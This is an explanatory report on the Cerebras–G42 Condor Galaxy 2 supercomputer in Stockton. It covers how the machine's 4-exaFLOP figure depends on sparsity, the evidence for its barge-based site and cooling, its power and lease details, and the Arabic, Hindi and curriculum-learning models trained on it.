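# Condor Galaxy 2, the Cerebras–G42 supercomputer in Stockton, California

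## The machine and what "4 exaFLOPs" means

Condor Galaxy 2 (CG-2) is a supercomputer in Stockton, California, for training AI models. It consists of 64 identical computers, each with a single processor about 21 centimetres square. The chip maker Cerebras Systems and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 announced it in November 2023 as the second of nine machines in a planned network called Condor Galaxy. An exaFLOP, as the companies use the word, is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. In March 2024, Cerebras (2024) counted 8 exaFLOPs of the network as delivered, which is the combined advertised speed of the first two machines. CG-2 accounts for 4 of those exaFLOPs, but most of the operations counted are multiplications by zero that the machine skips. Its maximum speed for ordinary training is about 0.48 exaFLOPs, roughly an eighth of the advertised speed.

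Cerebras was founded in 2016 and is based in Sunnyvale, California. Its main product is the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), a processor that takes up almost a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many separate chips. CG-2 uses the second generation, the WSE-2, inside a computer called the CS-2. Cerebras also runs data centers. It went public in 2026, and Wheatley's *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (2026) covered its first results as a listed company that June. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $510 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*, about 86% of revenue comes from two customers, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), both in Abu Dhabi. This matters because MBZUAI researchers wrote some of the evidence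 below.

G42 is a holding company. Cerebras' *Introducing Condor Galaxy 1* (2023) described the group as 22,000 people in 25 countries, with nine operating companies that included a cloud provider and an AI research institute. G42 was both a customer of Cerebras and an investor in it, but Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that by December 2025 G42 was no longer listed as a shareholder.

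### What a wafer-sized chip changes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training runs text through the layers, measures how wrong the model's prediction was, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats. This takes 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory for every billion parameters, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU) for AI, has 80 gigabytes, so training a model of 70 billion parameters would require 7 to 14 H100s for memory alone.

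If a model fits on one GPU, engineers can simply copy it onto every GPU and give each copy different text (data parallelism). If it doesn't fit, they have to divide the model itself. They can put different layers on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results from one to the next (pipeline parallelism), or split the arithmetic of one layer among several GPUs (tensor parallelism), which takes so much communication that it generally stays inside one server. Lie (2023), in *Inside the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Cluster*, reviewed published training runs and concluded that the largest models need all three methods at once, in an arrangement built specially for each cluster. Sean Lie is Cerebras's co-founder and chief hardware architect, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the difficulty is real. By the company's own count, software for training a model on a GPU cluster averages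 about 38,000 lines of code, compared with 1,200 for a standard model on its machines.

The WSE-2 has 850,000 small processing cores and 2.6 trillion transistors on 46,225 square millimetres of silicon, about 56 times the area of the largest GPU of its day (Lie, 2022, *Cerebras Architecture Deep Dive*). Each core has 48 kilobytes of very fast memory beside it, for a total of 40 gigabytes.

The wafer's 40 gigabytes of memory is half of what an H100 has, and far too little for a 70-billion-parameter model. But the wafer has enough cores, close enough together, to compute any one layer of a large model without dividing it, so the parameters can be stored outside the chip and sent to it one layer at a time. Cerebras calls this weight streaming ("weights" is another word for parameters). Because no layer is too big for one chip, the engineers again need only data parallelism.

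### One training step

At the start of each step, servers read separate portions of the training data and send a different batch to each CS-2. MemoryX, a bank of servers with ordinary memory and flash storage, holds all the parameters and sends out those of the first layer. SwarmX, the network between MemoryX and the CS-2s, copies them to each CS-2 through a tree of servers. Each server can pass what it receives to four machines, so three levels reach 64 CS-2s (4 × 4 × 4). Lie's design for a cluster of that size has 252 SwarmX servers.

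Every CS-2 now receives the same parameters but holds its own data. Each arriving parameter triggers multiplications with the data stored on the cores, and the chip does not keep the parameter afterwards. The results stay on the wafer as input to the next layer, whose parameters MemoryX then sends. After the last layer, MemoryX streams the layers again in reverse order, and each CS-2 computes the gradients, which measure how much and in which direction a change in each parameter would alter the error.

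The 64 sets of gradients differ because they come from different batches. They travel back through SwarmX, where each server sums as many as four incoming streams into one, so MemoryX receives a single total. MemoryX's processors use that total to update the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values.

This scheme requires a lot of network traffic, because each step sends the whole model across the network twice and returns a full set of gradients. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Each CS-2 has twelve 100-gigabit links, according to the trade publication The Next Platform, so sending the model once takes about a second. The batch of data on each wafer has to be large enough to keep the cores busy for at least that long.

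G42 announced CG-2 with 54 million cores across its 64 CS-2s, 72,704 conventional AMD processor cores to feed them data, and 388 terabits per second of internal network bandwidth. The standard configuration supports models of up to 600 billion parameters, and an extended one supports up to 100 trillion. Both limits are based on what the external memory can hold, while the time needed to train such a model depends on the machine's arithmetic speed.

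### Where the 4 exaFLOPs come from

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), whose models were trained on CG-2, gives each CS-2 a peak of 62.5 "AI PetaFLOPs". An exaFLOP is 1,000 petaFLOPs, so 64 CS-2s would reach the advertised 4 exaFLOPs. But *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by Cerebras staff, gives the CS-2 a peak of 7.5 petaFLOPs in half precision, which means 16-bit numbers. G42 names the same format for the 4 exaFLOPs. At 7.5 petaFLOPs each, 64 CS-2s would reach 0.48 exaFLOPs.

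The hardware specifications support the lower number. According to Lie's 2022 presentation, each core has four units that can multiply and add 16-bit numbers once per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.1 billion cycles per second. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately, as is usual, 850,000 cores × 4 units × 2 operations × 1.1 billion cycles per second comes to 7.48 petaFLOPs. The wafer has no other arithmetic units that could supply the remaining 55 petaFLOPs.

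Cerebras has disclosed the source of the difference, but not always. The same presentation lists the WSE-2 at "75 PFLOPS FP16 Sparse" and 7.5 PFLOPS dense, with a note that the sparse figure assumes a tenfold gain from sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero). When Cerebras (2022) unveiled Andromeda, an earlier cluster of 16 CS-2s, it gave both the sparse and dense figures. Its specification for Condor Galaxy 1, which has the same 64 CS-2s as CG-2, lists "4 exaFLOPS of AI compute at FP16 with sparsity". G42's announcement of CG-2 refers only to "16-bit AI compute", without mentioning sparsity.

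| System | CS-2s | Sparse peak | Dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CS-2 | 1 | 62.5 or 75 petaFLOPs | 7.5 petaFLOPs |
| Andromeda | 16 | about 1 exaFLOP | 120 petaFLOPs |
| CG-2 | 64 | 4 exaFLOPs | 480 petaFLOPs (calculated) |

The figure of 62.5 petaFLOPs probably comes from rounding. Sixteen CS-2s at 75 petaFLOPs each would make 1.2 exaFLOPs, which Cerebras advertised as "more than 1", and 1 exaFLOP divided by 16 is 62.5 petaFLOPs. That would also answer The Next Platform's question about why Cerebras claimed an eightfold gain from sparsity for Andromeda when Nvidia claimed only a twofold gain for its GPUs. The eightfold figure appears to be rounded down from a tenfold gain, which is itself based on an assumption about the model.

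The missing label has misled people. AnandTech's *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers* described the 4 exaFLOPs of Condor Galaxy 1 as "dense", but Cerebras meant sparse. The chip analyst Gwennap used the dense figure for the WSE-2 in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*.

### When skipped zeros speed up training

Multiplying by zero and adding the result changes nothing, so a machine can skip these operations without losing accuracy. On the WSE-2, each arriving parameter triggers its own multiplications, so the cluster does not send the zeros, which saves both arithmetic and bandwidth. The zeros can be anywhere in the model, in any pattern.

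A CS-2 reaches 62.5 petaFLOPs by this count only if it can skip 88% of the multiplications because they involve a zero. For 75 petaFLOPs, it must skip 90%. A model trained in the usual way has almost no parameters that are exactly zero, so whoever trains the model must deliberately set most of them to zero, keep them there during training, and accept any effect on the model's quality.

Researchers have tried this on Cerebras hardware. *SPDF* (2023), short for sparse pre-training and dense fine-tuning, describes a method of training a model with most of its parameters at zero and restoring them for a final stage. It includes a graph, taken from an earlier talk by Lie, of measured against theoretical speedup on a CS-2 at various levels of sparsity. The graph covers one multiplication by a 12,000 × 12,000 matrix, the size found in a layer of the language model GPT-3. *Enabling High-Sparsity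 Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) reports "a tangible increase" in training performance from sparse models on the later CS-3, again with a graph for a single matrix multiplication. The speedup is therefore real, but a full training step also includes work that zeroed parameters do not shorten, so a tenfold gain on one multiplication would be a smaller gain on the whole step.

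The software is another limit. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) found that Cerebras's interface for PyTorch, the standard programming library for AI, had some support for sparsity but still stored each matrix in full, with a separate mask showing where the zeros were. The researchers wrote their own low-level code instead.

The training that users have documented on CG-2 is dense. Zhang and colleagues trained small models with a standard design based on Meta's Llama 3.2. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centered language models trained on CG-1 and CG-2, lists the models' architecture and training settings in detail and does not include zeroed parameters among them. One component of the Jais 2 models produces many zeros among the intermediate results, but the skipping in Lie's account of weight streaming applies to parameters.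 The relevant ceiling for dense training is therefore 0.48 exaFLOPs, and real runs will fall below it, as they do on any machine.

The 600-billion-parameter claim shows how much this matters. Dey and colleagues used 2.3 × 10²² operations to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. They note that at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the number of operations grows with the square of the model's size, so a 600-billion-parameter model would need about 4.9 × 10²⁵. That would take CG-2 under five months at 4 exaFLOPs, but more than three years at 0.48 exaFLOPs, with every core busy throughout. CG-2 can hold a model of that size, but it would not be sensible to train one on it from scratch.

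### CG-2 in H100s

Analysts often express computing capacity as a number of H100s. *Colossus 2*, a page that the research group Epoch AI last updated in August 2026, equates 1,112,000 H100s with 2.20 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 1.98 petaFLOPs per chip. At 16 bits, the dense speed is half that, 0.99 petaFLOPs, in line with the roughly 1 petaFLOP per chip in Kundu and colleagues' tables. Dividing CG-2's 480 petaFLOPs by 0.99 gives about 485 H100s. This estimate uses peak speeds, and neither company has published such a number.

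Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,112,000 H100s. It is one of the largest AI sites now running and has around 2,300 times the dense capacity of CG-2. CG-2's 4 exaFLOPs is a sparse figure, so comparing it with the H100's dense figure would wrongly make CG-2 look equivalent to about 4,000 H100s.

The same mismatch appears in published research. Kundu and colleagues report that a rack of CS-3s has nearly eight times the 16-bit peak performance of a rack of H100s. For each CS-3 they use 125 petaFLOPs, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as a sparse figure for which Cerebras has disclosed no dense equivalent.

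### Does it scale from 1 to 64?

A peak figure for 64 computers is of little use if coordinating them slows them down. G42 claims that CG-2 delivers "near-linear performance scaling from 1 to 64 CS-2 systems", and that no known GPU cluster does this. With perfectly linear scaling, 64 CS-2s would finish a job 64 times as fast as one. The design makes near-linear scaling plausible because the CS-2s only have to combine their gradients, which SwarmX adds up on the way back to MemoryX.

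The Jais 2 report comes closest to a confirmation from actual use. It states that scaling to 64 CS-2s "delivered close to a 64× speedup with minimal overhead", but gives no timings. Cerebras staff co-wrote the report with MBZUAI and Inception, a G42 company, so every party to it had either sold the machine or paid for it. Zhang and colleagues, who work at MBZUAI and the École Polytechnique in France, also state that performance scales linearly up to 64 systems. Their statement is hard to count as a second observation, because their description of the hardware matches the Jais 2 report almost word for word in places, which suggests a common text from the supplier.

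Dey and colleagues measured training speed on the smaller Andromeda, running 100 training steps at each cluster size and increasing the amount of data along with the number of CS-2s. Sixteen systems were between 14.5 and 15.9 times as fast as one, depending on the model. They also tested the harder case, in which the total batch stays the same and each system's share shrinks as more are added. Eight CS-2s were 7.9 times as fast as one on a model with 6.7 billion parameters, but only 7.1 times as fast on a model with 1.3 billion, where each system's share had dropped to 66 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

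That last result suggests where the 64-fold claim should hold. The largest Jais 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, trained for part of its run on batches of 1,920 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Divided among 64 systems, such a batch gives each wafer nearly twice as many tokens as in the 7.1-fold case, with far more arithmetic per token, so a speedup close to 64 is believable. Zhang and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter models with a total batch of 528 shorter sequences. Across all of CG-2, that would be about eight sequences per wafer, so near-linear scaling seems unlikely. This may matter little in practice, because the software can divide the cluster among many smaller jobs.

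People with no stake in Cerebras or G42 have published few measurements of CS-2s, and none appears to time the same job on 1 and then on 64 of them. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) covers training and inference (running a finished model) on a CS-2 but does not test a cluster the size of CG-2. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois compared a dozen CS-2s with part of its GPU supercomputer Polaris on a model of the coronavirus genome. The Cerebras cluster finished in less than a day and 600 GPUs took over a week, but this account, published in The Next Platform, comes from Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model once on a CS-2 and once on Nvidia's A100, and the scores differed by less than 0.5% on all eight benchmarks. This is good evidence that the hardware does not change the quality of the result, but it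 does not show how fast the CS-2 is.

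## The installation in Stockton

By March 2024, CG-2's 64 CS-2s were almost certainly on a barge in the Port of Stockton, about 90 kilometres from Cerebras's headquarters. The location is an inference from dates, power and the lack of another plausible site, because neither the site lease nor the barge operator's account of its tenant names CG-2.

### From plan to delivery

Cerebras and G42 originally planned to use other sites. When they unveiled Condor Galaxy 1 (CG-1) in July 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that more systems would follow in Austin, Texas, and Asheville, North Carolina, during 2024. The companies' own announcement, republished by TechPowerUp, gave the date as early 2024. In November 2023 they announced CG-2, on which work had already begun, and gave its location only as California. They wrote in that announcement, published by Industry Today as *Cerebras and G42 Complete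 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer*, that customers could use CG-1 "now" and that CG-2 "will deliver" its 4 exaFLOPs.

On March 13, 2024, Cerebras counted CG-2 among the machines already delivered, though this could mean that the hardware had arrived but users were not yet running jobs on it. The companies do not appear to have announced the day it started running. Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft of the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, discloses that Cerebras signed a 41-month lease for data center space in Stockton on November 10, 2023, and that the lease began on January 4, 2024. If this space was CG-2's home, the installation probably took place in the ten weeks between January 4 and the March announcement, which fits the original target of early 2024.

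Neither company seems to have explained why Austin and Asheville dropped out. The closest explanation comes from the barge's operator, Nautilus Data Technologies, which credits the deal to how quickly it could get the space ready. That is a sales claim, but it is believable because in November 2023 Cerebras needed a building that could power and cool a machine due within months. Stockton was also convenient because Cerebras assembles and tests its wafers in Sunnyvale.

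### The evidence for Stockton

On December 13, 2023, Nautilus Data Technologies (2023) announced that an AI company, which it did not name, had signed a contract for 2.5 megawatts (MW) in Stockton. In this kind of arrangement, called colocation, the customer brings its own computers and rents space, power and cooling, usually priced by the power the computers may draw. Nautilus identified the customer as Cerebras the following year in *Cerebras Deploys World’s Fastest AI Chip at Nautilus*. Cerebras's filing refers to the other party to its lease only as the "owner and landlord" of a data center in Stockton, but the city and timing match the Nautilus contract, so the two are very likely the same deal.

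Several facts connect that deal to CG-2. Cerebras signed the lease in the same month that it announced a new supercomputer in California. The size of the deal also fits CG-2, as the power calculation below shows. Cerebras needed hardware it could install in early 2024 and did not announce the CS-3 until that March, so a large installation planned in November 2023 would most naturally have used CS-2s.

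CG-2 is also hard to place anywhere else. In June 2024, Cerebras stated that all its data center facilities were in California and that it expected to manage another in Texas on behalf of a customer. The Texas site fits Condor Galaxy 3 (CG-3), which Cerebras' *AI Supercomputers* places in Dallas. When Cerebras listed its data centers in March 2025, three were already online, in Santa Clara, Stockton and Dallas, and it ran all three jointly with G42. CG-1 is in Santa Clara, which leaves Stockton as the only one of these sites without a known Condor Galaxy machine and CG-2 as the only one of the first three machines without a known site.

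The main alternative is that both CG-1 and CG-2 were in Santa Clara and that Cerebras rented the barge for its own cloud service. The filing is consistent with this, because Cerebras takes colocation space both for itself and on behalf of customers. Nautilus also wrote that the contract allowed Cerebras to start offering "its AI services" sooner, without mentioning G42. But this alternative would require about 2 MW of extra space in Santa Clara and a second large cluster in Stockton that Cerebras never announced, so CG-2 was very likely in Stockton.

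Nautilus's account is slight evidence the other way. It is about the WSE-3 and the CS-3, and in it Cerebras's chief operating officer, Dhiraj Mallick, praises the site as a home for the newer chip. Nautilus published it after the WSE-3 launch, so the companies may have been promoting the latest product. Taken literally, though, the account's title means that some CS-3s were in Stockton as early as 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *Nautilus secures 2.5MW agreement with Cerebras at floating California data center* did not connect the site to CG-2 either. It reported Cerebras's lease on the barge but still gave Austin and Asheville as the sites of the next two Condor Galaxy machines.

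### How the barge cools its computers

The barge floats on the San Joaquin River. According to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Vessel*, it was Nautilus's first facility and took six years to develop. Its total capacity is about 7 MW, of which Nautilus Data Technologies' *Stockton 1 Data Center* lists 6.5 MW as available for computers. It has four rooms, which Nautilus calls vaults, with capacities from 1 to 2.5 MW. Cerebras's contract matches the capacity of the largest vault, so it may have taken the whole room. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, had contracted for another 1 MW in 2022.

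Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Many data centers remove it with chillers, which work like large refrigerators, or with cooling towers, which evaporate water. The barge uses the river instead, through two separate loops of water:

1. Purified water circulates through the data halls in a closed loop and picks up heat from the computers.
2. Pumps draw river water into a heat exchanger, where it flows past the warm purified water with a barrier between them. Heat crosses the barrier, but the two streams never mix.
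3. The purified water returns to the computers, and the river water goes back to the river.

The river water leaves the exchanger about 4°F (a little over 2°C) warmer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI company to deploy 2.5MW at Nautilus Stockton floating data center*. At that rise, removing 2.5 MW of heat takes roughly 250 litres of river water per second, based on the heat capacity of water. Nautilus advertises "zero water consumption" because all of this water returns to the river, whereas a cooling tower loses water to the air.

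Without chillers, the barge also needs less electricity for cooling. Nautilus reports a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 in every season, meaning that the data center draws 1.15 times the power that reaches its computers. At that ratio, 2.5 MW of computers would need about 0.4 MW more for cooling and other overheads.

### Why 30 kW racks were hard to house

Cerebras required 30 kilowatts (kW) for each rack, the standard cabinet that holds computers in a data center. That is far more than operators of ordinary air-cooled halls usually plan for, and so much heat is difficult to remove from one cabinet. Removing 30 kW with a coolant that warms by 15°C takes about 1.7 cubic metres of air per second, or about half a litre of water per second. Fans can move that much air through one rack, but a room full of such racks needs very large air handlers, and hot exhaust tends to flow back into the intakes.

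Nautilus already had water in the data halls, which made the cooling problem much smaller. It combines rear-door heat exchangers, which are radiators on the backs of the racks that cool exhaust air before it enters the room, with direct liquid cooling, which pipes water to the equipment itself. But Data Center Dynamics described the site in late 2023 as supporting racks of "20kW+", so Cerebras's requirement was probably above what Nautilus normally provided. Nautilus now advertises 55 kW per rack.

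Nautilus Data Technologies reports that it met the 30 kW requirement within 60 days. It does not say when the 60 days began, but Cerebras's lease started 55 days after the signing, which supports the claim. Cerebras also agreed to pay a one-time fee of $2.7 million for custom installation, which suggests substantial building work. Cerebras paid no rent or power charges for the first five months. From June 2024 it owed about $600,000 a month, rising to $700,000 for the last year, plus metered electricity. Cerebras put the fixed payments over the lease at $23.2 million, apparently excluding the installation fee.

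### Does the machine fit into 2.5 MW?

Andromeda, with its 16 CS-2s, reportedly drew about 500 kW. The source of that figure is unclear, so any estimate for CG-2 based on it is rough. It works out to about 31 kW per CS-2, including its share of the servers that feed it. At that rate, CG-2's 64 CS-2s would need 2 MW, or 80% of the contracted power.

The rack requirement provides a check that does not depend on Andromeda. A contract for 2.5 MW supports 83 racks at 30 kW each. With one CS-2 per rack, the 64 systems would use at most 1.92 MW, leaving 19 racks, or 0.58 MW, for everything else. Most of the rest is conventional servers. CG-2's 72,704 AMD cores would come to 1,136 processors if each has 64 cores. At around 250 watts apiece, the processors would draw a little under 0.3 MW, not counting memory, storage and network equipment. This estimate leaves less spare power than the Andromeda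 figure implies, but the CS-2 racks are unlikely to draw their full 30 kW all the time.

A customer would order about 2.5 MW for a machine of this size, including a sensible margin. The match alone is not enough to identify CG-2, because Nautilus sells space in blocks and any cluster of about 60 to 80 Cerebras systems would fit equally well.

The same estimate suggests that, at peak performance, CG-2 is less energy-efficient than Nvidia's H100s for dense training. Its dense peak is equivalent to about 485 H100s. Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kW, so 485 of them would draw roughly 0.6 MW, less than a third of the estimate for CG-2. The comparison is a little unfair to Cerebras, since the Nvidia figure leaves out the external network and storage, and the WSE-2 is an older chip than the H100. Cerebras claimed in its filing to deliver three times the performance per watt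 of the leading eight-GPU servers, but by then it was selling the CS-3.

### From training to inference

By March 2025, Cerebras listed Stockton as one of eight inference data centers and marked it "online". It said the eight together held thousands of CS-3s. Cerebras alone owned and operated the hardware in Oklahoma City and Montreal, and it ran the other six sites, including Stockton, jointly with G42. Data Center Frontier's *Cerebras Unveils Six Data Centers to Meet Accelerating Demand for AI Inference* described G42 as the operator of those six and did not mention a joint role for Cerebras.

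It is unclear what happened to the CS-2s. If the published research is accurate, they were still in use for at least part of autumn 2024, since Zhang and colleagues' CG-2 models follow the design of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in late September of that year. The March 2025 announcement describes all eight sites together, including five that had not yet opened, so it is consistent with Stockton holding either only CS-3s or both generations.

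Power limited how many CS-3s Cerebras could have added. At about 31 kW per system, 2.5 MW is enough for 80 systems, so Cerebras could have added about 16 CS-3s to the original 64 CS-2s without renting more space. To add more, it would have had to remove CS-2s or expand into the rest of the barge, where up to 3 MW may have been free if Cerebras and Backblaze were the only large tenants. Even the whole barge could power only around 200 systems, a small part of the "thousands" in the announcement.

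According to Nautilus Data Technologies, the WSE-3 has twice the performance of the WSE-2 for the same power and price. Cerebras and G42 could have doubled the site's capacity by replacing each CS-2 with a CS-3, with little or no change to the barge's power and cooling. Since space was limited and Cerebras was trying to expand its inference service quickly, it probably replaced at least some of the CS-2s. If it replaced all of them, CG-2 as the companies announced it no longer exists in Stockton.

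The March 2025 list is the last dated evidence that the site was operating. The lease suggests that Cerebras was still there in 2026, because the higher monthly charge took effect in June 2026 and the original term runs until May 31, 2027. Unless the parties have changed the agreement, Cerebras will have to renew the lease or move its machines off the barge by then.

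## Models and research trained on the machine

Researchers have reported using CG-2 for at least four projects: two Arabic–English language models called Jais 2, two Hindi–English models called Nanda, a Kazakh model called Sherkala, and a study of how to order a model's training text. Jais 2 needed over ten times as much computation as the other three projects combined, but part of that computation ran on CG-1.

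### How the Jais 2 team used the clusters

Jais 2 has 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions, both trained from scratch. The paper *Jais 2* describes the work as a joint effort by MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras. Inception publishes the finished models for anyone to download. The larger model also powers a public chat app, running on Cerebras hardware at up to 2,000 tokens per second.

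The team used CG-1 and CG-2 for small test models, the main training run, a second round of training on selected text, and training on over 20 million pairs of instructions and answers. The clusters also ran direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. Only the last stage, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), ran on Nvidia A100s and H100s. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

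The team's description of its hardware doesn't explain the switch to Nvidia, but the design of the CS-2 clusters suggests a reason. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and with weight streaming, the cluster would have to send all 70 billion parameters to the wafers again for every token. At about a second per token, a 500-token answer would take over eight minutes, although the cluster could generate many answers in parallel. GPUs can avoid this repeated transfer by keeping the parameters in their own memory.

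It is unclear how the team divided the rest between CG-1 and CG-2. The final runs used "up to 64 CS-2 systems", the size of one cluster, so probably no run spanned both. The largest run may have been mostly or entirely on either machine.

### Data and design

The training data contained 624 billion Arabic tokens and about 1.6 trillion tokens of other material, mainly web text, mathematics and computer code. For the Arabic part, the team applied looser filters to the source text for the first Jais model and added poetry, religious texts, scientific writing and text in 17 dialects.

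The team chose the data mix by running 56 studies on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, then testing the two best mixes at 6.7 billion. Using about twice as much English as Arabic worked well but would have left some of the Arabic text unused. The final mix was 28% Arabic, 40% web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text.

For the last tenth of the computation, the team raised the share of mathematics in the training data to 40% and cut Arabic to 20%. It reports gains of 5–9% from changes of this kind, but in its published comparison on a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the Arabic average rose only from 42.52 to 42.66 and the English average from 47.50 to 47.71. The mathematics score fell from 3.36 to 2.35.

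Jais 2's most unusual design feature is the width of its layers. Each layer has a block that expands the data to a larger width, applies a simple function and shrinks it again. Jais 2 expands the data eightfold, more than twice as much as Meta's Llama 3. The team also designed a new vocabulary of 150,272 tokens to represent Arabic text in fewer tokens, which reduces the computation needed to process it.

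The team searched for good training settings on a model with 100 million parameters and 68 layers, as many layers as the largest Jais 2, because searching at full size would have taken a great deal of compute. It then carried the settings over to the full-size model using maximal update parameterization, a way of scaling a model so that the best settings for a small version also work for a large one.

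### Results against other open models

The team compared Jais 2 with other models that anyone can download, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They used six of the seven tasks in the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2 (OALL2), which consists mainly of multiple-choice tests. AraGen has 279 questions that call for written answers, which another language model grades.

| Model | OALL2 average (%) | AraGen score (%) |
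|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 79.36 | 70.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.23 | 61.29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.20 | 62.58 |
| Jais 2 8B | 72.40 | 58.64 |
| Fanar 9B | 68.97 | 53.16 |
| ALLaM 7B | 67.29 | 53.16 |

These are large leads, though the larger model scored below Llama 3.3 on school exam questions and below Qwen2.5 on a translated test of general knowledge. The benchmarks are not fully independent of the developers. Ali El Filali, first author of the papers on both benchmarks, is also among Inception's authors on the Nanda models, and MBZUAI supplied the translated knowledge test. The AraGen questions are public, so some may be in the training data.

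The team calls Jais 2 70B the best open model at translating from standard Arabic and English into dialects, but the model ranks third in its size class in the accompanying table. It averages 19.68 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 25.20 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### How much computation Jais 2 needed

The team does not appear to have published how long training took, but the number of tokens allows an estimate. The Arabic and other text add up to about 2.2 trillion tokens. Two other calculations give similar totals. If 624 billion Arabic tokens were 28% of the mix, the total was 2.23 trillion. The team's design studies used 31 tokens per parameter, which would be 2.17 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters.

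Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. For the larger model, this comes to 6 × 70 billion × 2.2 trillion, or about 9.2 × 10²³ operations.

| Assumed speed of one 64-system cluster | Estimated time for Jais 2 70B |
|---|---|
| Dense peak, 0.48 exaFLOPs | 22 days |
| 40% of dense peak | 56 days |
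| Advertised speed, 4 exaFLOPs | under 3 days |

The 40% is an assumption. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues estimate that training one of their small models takes 84 hours on an A100, which works out to using about a third of that chip's dense peak speed. Network traffic probably did not slow Jais 2's training much. Early in the run, each step needed about seven seconds of arithmetic at peak speed and about three seconds to send the parameters twice and return the gradients, and the cluster can do much of the arithmetic and communication at the same time.

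The estimate leaves out the later training stages and the attention computation, which would add up to about a tenth for sequences of this length. One cluster would therefore realistically need around two months. A schedule based on the advertised 4 exaFLOPs would have been off by a factor of about 20.

### Does it help to read easy text first?

Zhang and colleagues used CG-2 to test whether models learn faster when they start with easy text, an approach called curriculum learning, instead of the usual shuffled data. They trained over 200 models. Those in the main experiments had half a billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. The team measured a document's difficulty in six ways, including its length, vocabulary variety, readability and compressibility.

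They tried three ways of ordering the text:

- **Strict order.** The model read every document from easiest to hardest. Sorting by vocabulary raised the best average score by 1.8% over shuffled data, with 17.9% fewer training steps.
- **Difficulty groups.** The researchers split the text into ten groups and shuffled within each. Sorted by compressibility, the model matched the best shuffled result in 39.5% fewer steps.
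- **Repeated rounds.** The model went from easy to hard ten times, with new text each time. With compressibility as the measure, it scored 2.2% higher and needed 41.7% fewer steps to match the shuffled model, but four of the six measures brought no benefit.

The headline claim is an 18–45% reduction in training steps. The 45% figure comes from a model that reached only 99.5% of the shuffled model's best score, so about 42% is a fairer maximum. The advantage also tended to shrink towards the end of training.

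The gain from ordering the data lasted longer when the researchers ordered only the first part. The best model stopped the ordered phase early, at its best point, then trained on 10 billion shuffled tokens, and it scored 3.5% higher than a model trained only on shuffled text. Switching after all 10 billion ordered tokens gave a 2.6% gain. The gain was 2.1–3.2% with 1 billion parameters and 2.0% with 3 billion. A half-billion-parameter model still gained about 3.1% when its training was extended to 100 billion tokens.

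Part of the benefit may come from leaving text out, since some models did best before they reached the hardest documents, which are often badly written or garbled. To check this, the researchers trained a new model on a shuffled version of only the text that such a model had read up to its best point. The new model beat the ordinary shuffled one but not the ordered one, so the order itself seems to matter. The researchers also repeated six of the strongest settings, for three runs each, and the gains remained on average.

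However, these models were very weak. In the researchers' hardware comparison, a half-billion-parameter model scored 49% on WinoGrande, no better than guessing on a test with two options per question. It is hard to know whether gains of a few percent at this level would carry over to a model the size of Jais 2.

The study suited CG-2 well because its runs were small enough for the machine to handle dozens at once. Each run in the main experiments took about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a little over an hour on a single CS-2 at dense peak. CG-2's software takes jobs from a priority queue and can change the number of CS-2s assigned to a job while it is running.

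### The Hindi and Kazakh models

Nanda and Sherkala started from Meta's Llama models, which made them far cheaper than Jais 2. *Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat* (Choudhury, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 10-billion-parameter Nanda was trained entirely on CG-2. Its footnote on the machine cites the announcement of CG-1, but this is probably a citation error. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also names CG-2 for both that model and a later one with 87 billion parameters, and its appendix describes CG-2 specifically.

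Nanda-10B's release also indicates that CG-2 must have been in use by October 2024. Meta released Llama 3 in April that year, and AIwire (2024) reported the release of Nanda-10B on October 30.

The Nanda teams wanted to add Hindi to Llama without degrading its existing abilities. They inserted a new layer after every four existing ones, taking the smaller model from 32 layers to 40 and the larger from 80 to 100. At first, each new layer passed its input through unchanged, so the enlarged model behaved just like the original. The teams then froze the old layers and trained only the new ones, on 65 billion tokens of Hindi and about as much English.

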